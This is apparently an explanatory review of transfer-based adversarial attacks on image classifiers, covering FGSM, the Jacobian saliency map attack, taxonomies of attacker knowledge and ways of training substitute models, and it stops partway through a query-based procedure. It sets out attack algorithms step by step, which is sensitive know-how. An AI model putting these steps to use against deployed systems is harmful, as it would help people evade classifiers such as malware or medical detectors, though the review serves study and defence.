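# Transfer-based adversarial attacks with saliency maps and substitute models, and their need for training-data knowledge

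## Adversarial examples and what an attacker knows

A transfer attack is a way to make a machine learning model misclassify an input when the attacker cannot see inside the model. The attacker trains a second model, called the substitute, to do the same job and finds small changes to an input that make the substitute misclassify it. The attacker then submits the changed input to the real model, called the target, which often makes the same mistake. Some of these attacks use the substitute to compute a saliency map, which scores every part of the input so the attacker can tell which few parts are worth changing.

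Researchers disagree about what an attacker must know to carry out a transfer attack. A common view is that the attacker needs knowledge of the target's training data, the examples from which the target learned its task. On that view the attack is "grey-box", meaning that the attacker has partial knowledge, and the more usual term "black-box" understates what the attacker knew at the start. Whether this view is right depends largely on what counts as knowledge of the data, which could range from having the exact files the developer used to knowing only that the system reads handwritten digits.

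Adversarial examples were studied before they became well known through neural networks. *Wild Patterns*, a survey by Biggio and Roli (2017), traces the problem to work on spam filters in 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email's text could get the email past a simple filter without making it much harder to read.

### Classifiers, gradients and adversarial examples

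A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. The usual small dataset for classifiers is MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, so an MNIST classifier receives 784 numbers between 0 and 1, called features, and returns ten scores, one for each digit. The digit with the highest score is the answer. The classifier computes these scores through a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A neural network arranges this calculation in layers, each taking the previous layer's output, and the layout of the layers is the network's architecture.

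Training sets the model's weights. The developer collects labelled examples and chooses a loss, a number computed for each example that is small when the model gives the correct class a high probability and large when it does not. The most common loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The training program then computes the gradient, a list of derivatives, one for each weight, that show how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

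An attacker can hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input instead. This gradient has one entry per pixel and shows which pixels to brighten and which to darken to raise the loss. An input altered in this way is an adversarial example if the model misclassifies it but a person would still label it correctly. The change is called the perturbation. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the particular wrong answer the attacker chose.

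The perturbation has to be small, and its size can be measured in more than one way. The L0 count is the number of features the attacker changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single feature. Turning twenty white pixels of a digit fully black gives an L0 count of 20 and an L-infinity norm of 1, the maximum. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L0 count of 784 and an L-infinity norm of 0.1. Saliency maps rank features, so they suit a limit on the L0 count. That limit is also natural where each additional change makes the attack harder, as when the features are words in an email.

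For the L-infinity limit the simplest attack in wide use is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced with one formula:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and J the loss. The term ∇ₓ J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and the sign function keeps only the plus or minus sign of each entry. The attacker adds the resulting perturbation, η, to x, which moves each feature up or down by the same small amount ε. The formula uses the model's weights but no training data.

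Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such small shifts have an effect. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every feature by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total rises by ε times the average size of a weight times the number of features. The effect on the total therefore grows with the number of features, while the L-infinity norm of the shift stays at ε. With 784 pixels as features, an average weight size of 0.1 and an ε of 0.1, the total rises by 7.84, although each pixel contributes only about 0.01. Random noise of the same size does little, because its positive and negative effects cancel on average.

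Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen in them, and their measurements are consistent with this. With ε at 0.25 on MNIST, a simple one-layer classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered test images, and a more elaborate network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A shift of 0.25 is noticeable, but nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank, and people can still read the digits easily. On photographs, a much smaller ε of 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier.

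### The first reports of transfer

All of this assumes that the attacker has the weights. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), the paper that gave adversarial examples their name, provided the first sign that an attacker might manage without the weights. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation that would change a network's classification, then fed the resulting images to other networks, many of which misclassified them too. Among six MNIST models trained on the same images, the share of altered images that a second model misclassified ranged from 2% to 87.1%, depending on the pair.

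The paper tested whether shared training data might explain this. The 60,000 MNIST training images were divided into two halves with no image in common, and three small networks were trained. Networks A and B, which had layers of different sizes, learned from the first half. Network C had the same architecture as A but learned from the second half. The separate test images were then altered until each network misclassified all of its own, and each network was tested on the images made for the others. In a further round, the perturbations were amplified by about 40% on average.

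| Crafted on | Tested on | Training images | Error, smallest perturbation | Error, amplified perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | same half | 26.2% | 98% |
| B | A | same half | 6.25% | 96% |
| A | C | different halves | 5.9% | 43% |
| C | A | different halves | 8.2% | 27% |
| B | C | different halves | 5.1% | 22% |
| C | B | different halves | 8.2% | 50% |
| Random noise | A, B and C | none | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

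Adversarial examples still transferred between networks trained on different images. Even the lowest of these error rates is about twice what random noise of similar size caused, and the networks already misclassified about 2% of the unaltered test images. But with amplified perturbations, transfer was much more successful when the networks shared training data. For two networks with the same training images but different architectures, examples made on either one fooled the other almost every time. For A and C, which shared their architecture but no images, the rates were 43% and 27%. The pattern is much less clear with the smallest perturbations, where examples made on B fooled A only slightly more often than they fooled C. The experiment also used very small networks, only one of each kind, on an easy task. Both halves of the training data came from the same collection, so the results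 do not show how well the attack would work for an attacker whose data come from somewhere else.

The other early report came from computer security. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, originally from 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords appeared in a file's structure. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF but can hardly remove any without breaking the file, so the attack could only increase the counts, by at most 50 in total. The researchers repeatedly split a set of 500 malicious and 500 harmless files into 500 for training the detector and 500 for testing.

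The attacker knew the features and the type of classifier, but not the weights or the training files. The attacker took 100 files from the test portion of the data, had the target classifier label them, and trained a substitute on the result. An attacker with full knowledge could almost always evade a linear detector by adding 5 to 10 keywords. The probability of evasion was only slightly lower with the substitute, even though the substitute was trained on a fifth as many files as the target, none of them the same.

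Biggio and colleagues report in a footnote that they got similar results when they trained the substitute on the files' true labels instead of the labels the target assigned, because the target had classified nearly all of those files correctly. The attack therefore depended on the data, and querying the target added very little. The data also helped against neural networks, where following the gradient alone often failed because the network's output was almost flat around most malicious files. To address this, the researchers added a term that pulled each malicious file towards regions where harmless files are common, which they estimated from the attacker's own harmless samples. An attacker without such samples could not have trained the substitute or estimated these regions.

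Success rates need to be compared with care because papers measure them differently. The basic transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples crafted on the substitute that the target misclassifies. Szegedy and colleagues counted errors over all the altered images, including those that the target would have misclassified without the alteration. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, count untargeted successes only among the inputs that the target originally classified correctly. Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, report the fall in the target's accuracy, so an input that it already misclassified cannot count as a success.

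### Five grades of attacker

The PDF attacker lacked the weights but had similar data, knew the kind of model and could ask the target for labels. Attackers with other mixtures of knowledge are easy to imagine, and Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, put them in order. They list five grades, running loosely from the strongest attacker to the weakest:

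1. Training data and network architecture: the attacker has the training set, the training algorithm, the loss, the layout of the network and its weights.
2. Network architecture: the attacker has the layout and the weights, but not the data.
3. Training data: the attacker can collect a surrogate dataset from the same distribution as the target's training set, but does not know the architecture.
4. Oracle: the attacker can submit inputs of their own choosing and observe the outputs.
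5. Samples: the attacker has a collection of inputs with the target's outputs, but cannot choose the inputs.

Two of the names are misleading. "Architecture" here includes the weights, whereas most authors use the word for the layout alone. The attacker in the "training data" grade has only another sample from the same source, like the 100 PDF files, not the training data itself, and trains a commonly used network on it in the hope of approximating the target. Papernot and colleagues compare the oracle grade to a chosen-plaintext attack in cryptography, where the codebreaker picks messages and sees them enciphered. They compare the samples grade to a known-plaintext attack, where the codebreaker has pairs of messages and ciphertexts but didn't choose the messages. They expect such pairs to be useful only in very large quantities.

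A single scale of attacker knowledge has no place for someone who knows the network's architecture but not its weights, or for someone who combines similar data with queries, as the PDF attacker did. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018), by Suciu and colleagues, instead uses four separate scales: knowledge of the features, of the algorithm and of the training instances, and leverage, meaning which features the attacker can alter. The scale for training instances includes partial knowledge. One simulated attacker knows 70% of the target's training set, while others know 80% of it and have further samples from the same distribution.

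### From hidden weights to training data

Papernot and colleagues presented the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) together with their five grades. The attack computes the Jacobian, a table of the derivatives of every network output with respect to every input feature, and uses it to find the few features that push the network most strongly towards the attacker's chosen class. It works at the second grade, because an attacker needs only the network's layout and weights to compute the Jacobian for a given input. Papernot and colleagues state in a footnote that the algorithm does not require knowledge of the training dataset.

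The attack's formula contains no training data, but an attacker who cannot read the target's weights still needs some. Without the weights, the attacker cannot compute the target's Jacobian and needs a substitute model whose Jacobian resembles it. Training the substitute takes labelled inputs, and these presumably have to be like the target's own training inputs if the substitute is to respond to input changes as the target does.

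The argument is plausible, but each of its steps can be questioned. The move from hidden weights to a substitute holds only for attackers who want to compute exact derivatives. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, classify attacks by the information they use, and two of their four groups involve neither the weights nor a substitute:

- Gradient-based attacks use the model's own derivatives. JSMA and FGSM both belong here.
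- Score-based attacks use the scores or probabilities that the target returns, in effect estimating the gradient by trial. The group includes a variant of JSMA.
- Transfer-based attacks use a substitute.
- Decision-based attacks use only the target's final answer.

The Boundary Attack is decision-based. It starts from an input that the target already misclassifies, such as pure noise, and moves it towards the original image in random steps, keeping only those after which the target still misclassifies the result. The attacker does not train any model. An attacker who cannot see the target's weights therefore needs a substitute only if they cannot send the many queries this search requires, or if they want to craft the whole perturbation before the target's owner can notice anything.

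An attacker can also use substitute models trained by others. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (Hashemi, Cusack and Keller, 2018) mentions earlier research that crafted adversarial examples on several ready-made models at once and transferred them to the target. This attacker needs no dataset, but if the ready-made models were trained on the same public dataset as the target, the attacker still benefits indirectly from knowledge of the training data.

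The argument depends mostly on its remaining step, from needing training to needing similar training data, which is an empirical claim. Brendel and colleagues describe a counterexample, a substitute trained on synthetic inputs that the attacker generates and the target labels. They add that it works on data with little variety within each class, such as MNIST, but that nobody had yet shown it to work on more complex natural images. They wrote this in 2017, and researchers have since tried to extend such attacks to those images.

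How much the argument proves also depends on how similar "similar" has to be. There are four levels of data knowledge to keep apart:

- The exact training set. The attacker has the same examples as the target's developer, or a known part of them. Networks A and B in the MNIST experiment stand in this relation.
- Fresh samples from the same distribution. The attacker has different examples from the same source, as with the two halves of MNIST, the 100 PDF files, and the third of Papernot's grades.
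- Related data or labels only. The attacker has data from a similar but different source, or knows some of the classes that the target distinguishes.
- The task only. The attacker knows what the target is for.

The most common situation for a real attacker is probably having related data. Richards and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses a classifier to judge patients' pain from their faces. Someone trying to obtain drugs by deception could photograph faces and label them. But medicine has many competing ways of classifying pain, and this person would not know which labels the hospital uses or be able to send the system trial images to find out.

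Biggio and Roli point out that even an attacker at the lowest level of knowledge knows something about the data, because they know the task. For example, a network that tells animals apart must have learned from pictures of animals. In their notation, full knowledge of a system is a list (D, X, f, w) of the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the weights, and a hat marks any item that the attacker can only approximate. The list for the so-called zero-knowledge attacker still includes all four items, each with a hat. Richards and colleagues add that each label the target returns in response to a query carries some information about its whole training set.

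Both observations are correct, but they make it trivially true that transfer attacks need training-data knowledge. If knowing that a system recognises animals counts as knowledge of its training data, every attacker has such knowledge. Information leaked through queries is gained during the attack, so it cannot be a condition for starting one. The claim is informative only if it means that the attacker must begin with something above the lowest level of knowledge: related data, samples from the same distribution, or the training set itself.

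### Black-box, grey-box and white-box

The literature has no settled name for an attacker who has data but lacks the model's weights. According to Brendel and colleagues, transfer-based attacks do not need any details of the model but do "need information about the training data". In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that these attacks need access to that data. They were arguing for a rival method and had reason to stress what a substitute requires, but they applied the criterion consistently. They did not count the PDF attack as purely decision-based, even though the target supplied the labels, because the attacker still had to know the data distribution.

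Dong and colleagues also say that transfer-based attacks assume the training data is available, and they classify these attacks as black-box. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of twenty attacks, does too. It defines an attack as black-box if it does not require the model's structure and trained weights, but allows it to rely on knowledge of the training dataset, among other things.

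Richards and colleagues call the transfer attack grey-box, and object to the way most researchers have studied it. They question whether an attacker would realistically know nothing about the target's model yet have its exact training set and list of classes. They note that companies often publish what kind of model they use but rarely release their labelled data.

"Grey-box" is no more precise. Biggio and Roli use it for an attacker who typically knows the features and the type of model and can gather similar data. Hashemi and colleagues use it for an attacker who has no access to the training set but sees the target's output scores before they are converted into probabilities. The first attacker depends on data and the second on unusually detailed output from the target, so results for one don't predict results for the other.

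The closest thing to an official vocabulary is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s current taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters, which are the settings the developer chose for training. A black-box attacker has minimal or no knowledge of the system, but may be able to query the model. Grey-box attackers fall in between, and NIST's examples include one who has data distributed identically to the training data. By these definitions, a transfer attack is grey-box if the attacker has the exact training set or fresh samples from the same distribution, and black-box if the attacker knows only the task. The definitions do not settle how to classify an attacker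 who has related data from a different distribution.

NIST does not apply this scheme consistently. Its chapter on evasion, the term for attacks that alter inputs to a finished model, lists transfer among the methods for black-box settings, alongside methods that rely only on queries. The chapter later defines black-box evasion by the absence of any prior knowledge of the architecture or training data, and treats transfer under a separate heading, as a method for "restrictive threat models". JSMA also fits two categories. It matches one of NIST's grey-box examples, an attacker who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data. It also fits the evasion chapter's description of a white-box attacker, which requires full knowledge of the architecture and parameters but does not mention data.

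Some of these differences are only in terminology. The attacker with 100 PDF files is grey-box to Biggio and Roli and would be black-box to Mahmood and Rathbun, but has the same chance of success under either name. The name matters when people draw conclusions from it. A company that reads about a successful "black-box" attack may conclude that any stranger with an internet connection could repeat it, when the researchers had trained their substitute on the target's own training set. Keeping that data secret is a real defence if the attack needs it, but gives little protection if the data was merely convenient. Mahmood and Rathbun also warn that success rates from different papers are comparable only when the attackers had matching knowledge and limits, and two attacks called "black-box" may not meet that condition. Brendel and colleagues largely avoid the colour terms for this reason, and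 instead state what information each kind of attack uses.

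## The saliency map attack, step by step

JSMA runs on a model whose weights the attacker knows, either the target or a substitute. It uses the model's Jacobian to score the input's features and changes the highest-scoring ones by a large amount.

### The Jacobian

The Jacobian has one row for each of the classifier's outputs and one column for each input feature. The entry in row j and column i is the derivative ∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ, the rate at which output j changes as feature i increases. An MNIST classifier has ten outputs and 784 features, so its Jacobian has 7,840 entries. These entries differ from one input to the next because a neural network is not exactly linear.

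Unlike the gradients used in training and in FGSM, the Jacobian contains derivatives of the outputs themselves, not of the loss. Papernot and colleagues call it the "forward derivative" because they compute it from the input towards the output, one layer at a time. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's values, adds constants called biases, and passes the results through a fixed curve called the activation function. If hₖ stands for the values in layer k, Wₖ for its weights, bₖ for its biases and f for the activation function, then hₖ = f(Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ). The chain rule of calculus gives the derivative of each layer in terms of the layer before it:

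∂hₖ/∂xᵢ = f′(Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ) × (Wₖ · ∂hₖ₋₁/∂xᵢ)

Suppose a pixel feeds two neurons in the first layer, with weights 2 and −1, and the activation function has a slope of 0.5 at both neurons' current values. Raising the pixel by a tiny amount d changes the first neuron by d and the second by −0.5d. If an output adds up these two neurons with weights 3 and 4, it changes by 3d − 2d = d, so the derivative of that output with respect to the pixel is 1. The same calculation works for networks with more neurons and layers, as long as they have no loops and their activation functions have derivatives.

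Papernot and colleagues show why these derivatives are useful with a tiny network trained to compute the logical AND of two numbers. It should return 1 only if both inputs round to 1. For the input (1, 0.37), the network returns 0.11, which is correct after rounding. For (1, 0.43), it returns 0.95, which is wrong because 0.43 still rounds to 0. The derivative with respect to the second input has a sharp peak in this region and is small wherever either input is close to 0. An attacker who has computed this derivative knows where a small change to the second input will greatly change the output and where it will have almost no effect.

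### Scoring the features

Researchers first used saliency maps to display which pixels of an image had most influenced a classifier's answer. An adversarial saliency map instead scores each feature by how much changing it would push the model towards the attacker's chosen class, t. The score combines two numbers from the Jacobian:

αᵢ = ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ, the effect of feature i on the chosen class

βᵢ = Σ ∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ over all j ≠ t, the total effect of feature i on the other classes

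If the attacker intends to increase features, the score is:

S⁺(i) = 0 if αᵢ < 0 or βᵢ > 0; otherwise S⁺(i) = αᵢ · |βᵢ|

The first condition rejects a feature if increasing it would lower the output for the chosen class. The second rejects a feature if increasing it would raise the other outputs in total. The remaining features score highest when they raise the chosen class and lower the others by large amounts. For an attacker who intends to decrease features, the signs are reversed:

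S⁻(i) = 0 if αᵢ > 0 or βᵢ < 0; otherwise S⁻(i) = |αᵢ| · βᵢ

The outputs Z in these formulas are the logits, the raw scores that softmax, the network's last step, converts into probabilities. Papernot and colleagues chose the logits because softmax produces extreme derivatives, which make the map less accurate. Probabilities would also make the second condition redundant. They add up to 1, so when the chosen class gains, the others lose the same amount in total. β would then always equal −α, and the score would be α squared.

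Later tests comparing logits with probabilities gave mixed results. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, ran both versions of the attack with randomly chosen target classes. On MNIST, probabilities did better, with 45 pixels changed on average against 56 for logits. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, logits did better, with 58 changes against 110.

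### Why the attack changes pixels in pairs

Few single pixels meet both conditions, so the practical version of JSMA scores pixels in pairs. It adds the two pixels' α values, adds their β values, and applies the same conditions and product to these sums. A pixel that narrowly fails a condition can then still be chosen if the other pixel makes up the difference.

Papernot and colleagues give an example with two pixels:

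| | Effect on chosen class (α) | Effect on other classes (β) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 5 | 0.1 | rejected, because β is above 0 |
| Second pixel | −0.5 | −6 | rejected, because α is below 0 |
| Both together | 4.5 | −5.9 | score 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55 |

The first pixel in the pair greatly raises the output for the chosen class but also slightly raises the others. The second greatly lowers the other outputs and slightly lowers that of the chosen class. Larger groups would allow more such combinations, but the number of groups to compare grows very quickly with group size. A 784-pixel image already has 306,936 pairs.

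### The loop

The attacker chooses a target class, a step size θ and a distortion limit, which is the largest share of pixels the attack may change. The algorithm then repeats the following steps:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
2. Score every pair of pixels still available and select the pair with the highest score.
3. Change both pixels by θ.
4. Remove either pixel from the search if it has reached the minimum or maximum value.
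5. Stop if the model now assigns the target class, if the attack has reached the distortion limit, or if no pixels remain. Otherwise return to step 1.

The algorithm recomputes the Jacobian in every round because each change to the image alters the derivatives. With θ at 1, the setting Papernot and colleagues used, the attack raises each selected pixel to its maximum value in one step and removes it from the search. The attack never undoes a change, so an early mistake permanently uses up part of the distortion limit.

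### The original experiment

Papernot and colleagues tested JSMA on a version of LeNet, an early network for reading handwritten digits. They trained it on MNIST, and it classified 99.41% of the test images correctly. They took 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test sets and tried to turn every image into each of the nine other digits, making 270,000 attempts. They limited distortion to 14.5%, which allowed 56 rounds of changing two pixels.

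The network assigned the attacker's chosen class in 97.10% of attempts. Successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784, and each attempt took less than a second. The success rate was 97.05% both for training images and for test images the network had never seen, so starting from training images gave the attacker no advantage.

Decreasing pixel intensities instead of increasing them was much less successful, working in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts. Papernot and colleagues suggest that erasing parts of a digit removes information the network needs to assign any class confidently. Images were hard to turn into a 1 or a 7 and easy to turn into a 0, 8 or 9.

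The changed pixels are usually visible as specks, so the researchers also tested whether 349 people recruited online could still read the digits. In the main comparison, participants correctly classified 95.3% of unaltered digits, about 90% of digits with up to 14.29% of their pixels changed, and 71% of digits with more changed. The average successful attack changed well under 14.29% of the pixels, so most of the altered images probably still count as adversarial examples.

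The 97.10% success rate depends partly on the network. In *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020) used the same distortion limit on a slightly more accurate LeNet model, and JSMA succeeded on 87.34% of attempts on test images. When they repeated the attack on a less accurate version of the model, using 1,000 test images, the rate was 96.7%.

### Large images

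The computation JSMA needs rises steeply with the size of the image. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) points out that the Jacobian alone requires work proportional to the number of features times the number of classes. An attack that uses only the gradient of the loss doesn't need the full Jacobian. The search over pairs of features scales even worse, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

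Carlini and Wagner could not run JSMA on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their network took images of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 268,203 features, so comparing all pairs would have taken about 2³⁶ (69 billion) operations in every round. When they scored features one at a time instead, the success rate dropped sharply, and they recorded the attack as failing on every image.

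Their own attack found targeted examples for every ImageNet image while changing few pixels, so the problem was JSMA's search method. Their attack works in the opposite direction. It starts by allowing every pixel to change, finds an adversarial example, freezes the pixel that contributed least, and repeats until it can no longer find one. On MNIST it needed 16 pixels on average for a random target class, roughly a third as many as JSMA. But it was slow. In a small test on CIFAR-10, Combey and colleagues needed about an hour and a half to make nine examples with it, compared with 100 seconds for their improved versions of JSMA.

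Another way to reduce computation is to change more pixels per round. *Red-Teaming Segment Anything Model* (2024) describes an attack that changes the k highest-ranked pixels together. When k is 1, the attack is equivalent to a version of JSMA that changes one pixel per round, and when k is the total number of pixels, it becomes FGSM.

### Variants that change the score

The original score requires the attacker to fix a target class and decide in advance whether to increase or decrease pixels. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, removed these requirements in two steps. Their non-targeted JSMA applies the score to the correct class with the signs reversed, so it selects pixels whose increase lowers the model's output for that class and raises it for the others. It stops as soon as the model misclassifies the input. Maximal JSMA also compares all classes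 and both directions in every round and changes the pixel pair with the highest score. It records earlier changes to avoid moving the same pixel back and forth.

The added flexibility did not always reduce the number of changes. In one of Wiyatno and Xu's tests on MNIST, maximal JSMA changed 14.1 pixels on average, compared with 17.9 for the original attack and 18.8 for the non-targeted version. On CIFAR-10, the original needed the fewest changes, averaging 15.5, compared with 19.1 for maximal JSMA and 18.6 for the non-targeted version. But the comparison favoured the original, because Wiyatno and Xu counted only its easiest target class for each image, which an attacker would not know without trying several.

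A different weakness is that β gives every other class equal weight. Carlini and Wagner describe a pixel that would raise the chosen class by 10 and the least likely class by 15. JSMA can reject this pixel, although the least likely class has almost no chance of becoming the answer. Combey and colleagues address this with weighted JSMA, which multiplies each derivative in β by the current probability of its class, Fₖ. They derive the weights from the formula for the logarithm of the chosen class's probability:

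∂ log Fₜ/∂xᵢ = (1 − Fₜ) · ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ − Σ Fₖ · ∂Zₖ/∂xᵢ over all k ≠ t

A rise in another class's logit reduces the chosen class's probability only in proportion to Fₖ. Suppose the pixel in Carlini and Wagner's example also lowers the current answer's logit by 2. Suppose too that the current answer has probability 0.5 and the remaining classes have probabilities near zero. The original β is 15 − 2 = 13, so JSMA rejects the pixel. The weighted β is about −1, so weighted JSMA accepts it with a score of about 10.

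Taylor JSMA, from the same paper, also multiplies the derivatives by the distance between the pixel's current value and its maximum. A pixel at 0.9 can rise by only 0.1, so even a large derivative may be of little use. Combey and colleagues call both variants probabilistic because they use the class probabilities as weights. On correctly classified test images, with the same number of rounds allowed for both datasets, the results were:

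| | MNIST success | MNIST features changed | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.34% | 44.63 | 84.91% | 46.13 |
| Weighted JSMA | 96.98% | 38.10 | 94.99% | 38.82 |
| Taylor JSMA | 98.68% | 35.50 | 96.96% | 37.45 |

The feature counts are averages over successful attempts. Taylor JSMA succeeded more often than the original while changing fewer features. It also needed fewer rounds, which made it about 1.4 times as fast when generating examples one at a time. It still searches over pairs of features, and Combey and colleagues acknowledge that their variants do not scale to large images either.

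Sheatsley and colleagues treat the saliency map as a component that other attacks can use. In their version, a feature receives a non-zero score whenever its effect on the correct class and its total effect on the other classes have opposite signs, and the sign of the score determines the direction in which the attack changes the feature. They built 576 attacks from combinations of components of well-known attacks, including this map.

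### Later attacks that change few pixels

By 2018 there were faster ways to find sparse perturbations. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018), in *SparseFool*, start from the observation that the boundary between two classes is nearly flat close to a typical image. Their attack approximates the boundary with a flat surface and changes the feature that moves the image towards it fastest. If that feature reaches its limit first, the attack goes on to the next one. It repeats the approximation if the image has not crossed the real boundary, and never has to compare pairs. Modas and colleagues reported the median share of pixels changed and the average time per image:

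| Network and dataset | Pixels changed, SparseFool | Pixels changed, JSMA | Time, SparseFool | Time, JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.66% | 4.85% | 0.14 s | 0.66 s |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 1.07% | 2.25% | 0.34 s | 6.28 s |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 1.27% | 3.91% | 0.69 s | 8.73 s |

The comparison somewhat overstates SparseFool's advantage in the number of pixels. SparseFool moves the image towards the nearest wrong class, whereas Modas and colleagues gave JSMA a random target class, which was often a distant one, and counted any wrong answer as a success. The difference in speed on CIFAR-10 is too large to be explained mainly by the random targets, and is consistent with what we would expect from JSMA's search over pairs.

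The versions of JSMA that set pixels to their extreme values choose those pixels using derivatives, which describe only the effects of very small changes. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measured how well derivatives predict the effect of such large changes on the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit. On nine CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public collection of models built to resist attacks, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of changing a new pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28. On five ImageNet models, it was between −0.21 and 0.04.

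The attack in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses the gradient to choose candidate pixels but keeps a change only if it brings the model closer to a mistake. Without this check, the share of images that withstood the attack rose by 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points. JSMA has no such check. Its high success rate on LeNet suggests that the derivatives were a good enough guide for a small, undefended network, but this may not hold for harder targets. The paper lists JSMA among the early methods and compares its own attack with much newer ones. JSMA is still used as a component, however. *ARMOR* (2026) combines several attacks against classifiers that separate real images from fake ones, including JSMA with the original pair score.

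### A map of one model

A saliency map describes the model whose derivatives the attacker computed, and another model may respond differently to the same pixels. Evidence for this comes mainly from research on saliency maps as explanations, which often uses the same kind of derivatives. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and found that the gradient map changed. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) found considerable differences between the maps of two independently trained copies of the same architecture, for every method it tested.

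The maps may match more closely by region than by individual pixel. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) compared networks trained on separate parts of ImageNet and found that blurring made their maps more similar. Modas and colleagues saw something similar in SparseFool's perturbations of animal pictures. For all three networks they examined, the changed pixels lay around important areas such as the head, but the exact pattern differed, and they concluded that the perturbations were "mostly network dependent". These differences matter for JSMA because it changes so few pixels, and changing a pixel next to the right one may have little effect.

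The map probably captures some features that many models share. When Papernot and colleagues ran JSMA on a blank image, the pixels it added formed a recognisable digit for 0, 2, 3 and 5, and other digit classifiers would presumably respond to those shapes too. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which needs fewer changes, produced no recognisable digits from a blank image. This suggests that an attack can make fewer changes by relying more on the peculiarities of one model.

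A map's usefulness against another model therefore depends on how closely the two models' derivatives agree. Papernot and colleagues expected the success of transferred examples to depend on whether the attacker's network suited the task, and on the quality and size of the dataset the attacker had collected to train it.

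## Training a substitute model

An attacker can obtain a substitute in two classic ways. One is to collect labelled examples of the task and train a model on them. The other is to start with a few dozen unlabelled inputs, send them to the target for labels, and use a rough early substitute to choose what to send next. Collecting data can work without querying the target, but it requires a lot of labelling if the task is hard. Querying replaces most of that labelling with thousands of requests to the target.

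### Collecting labelled data

The attacker gathers inputs like those the target handles, labels them, and trains a substitute model with any architecture that suits the task. The attacker can then use the substitute to run FGSM, JSMA or any other attack that needs a model's weights. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) calls this straightforward, but assumes that the attacker already has a vast dataset.

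Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, measured how well adversarial examples transfer when the attacker's data come from the same source as the target's but do not overlap with them. They trained five neural networks on separate sets of 10,000 MNIST training images and altered 10,000 test images with FGSM at an ε of 0.3. For every pair of networks, at least 49% of the examples crafted on one fooled the other. When they repeated the test with logistic regression, the rates were above 94%.

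An attacker may need far fewer than 10,000 images. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) trained each target network on about 54,000 MNIST images and gave the attacker between 5 and 50 other images of each digit, labelled by the target. Increasing the attacker's total from 50 to 500 images raised the substitute's agreement with the target on test images from about 70% to 93%, and the untargeted transfer rate from 20% to 48%.

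MNIST is an easy task, however, and many commercial systems learn from much larger and more expensive datasets. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, argue that attackers without large labelled datasets of their own therefore cannot use the approach. They designed the query-based method to remove the need for such a dataset.

### Growing a dataset by querying the target

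In this method the attacker sees only the label that the target assigns to each input, not the probabilities behind it. The attack has five steps:

1. Collect a small set of inputs, S₀, that represent what the target normally receives. These are the seeds. For a digit classifier, ten images of each digit will do.
2. Choose an architecture for the substitute, F. For images, this would usually be a convolutional network, whose early layers look for the same small patterns all over the image.
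3. Send the target every input that does not yet have a label, and record the label O(x) that it returns for each input x.
4. Train the substitute from scratch on all the inputs and labels collected so far.
5. Make one new input from each existing input, add the new inputs to the set, and return to step 3. Stop after a fixed number of rounds.

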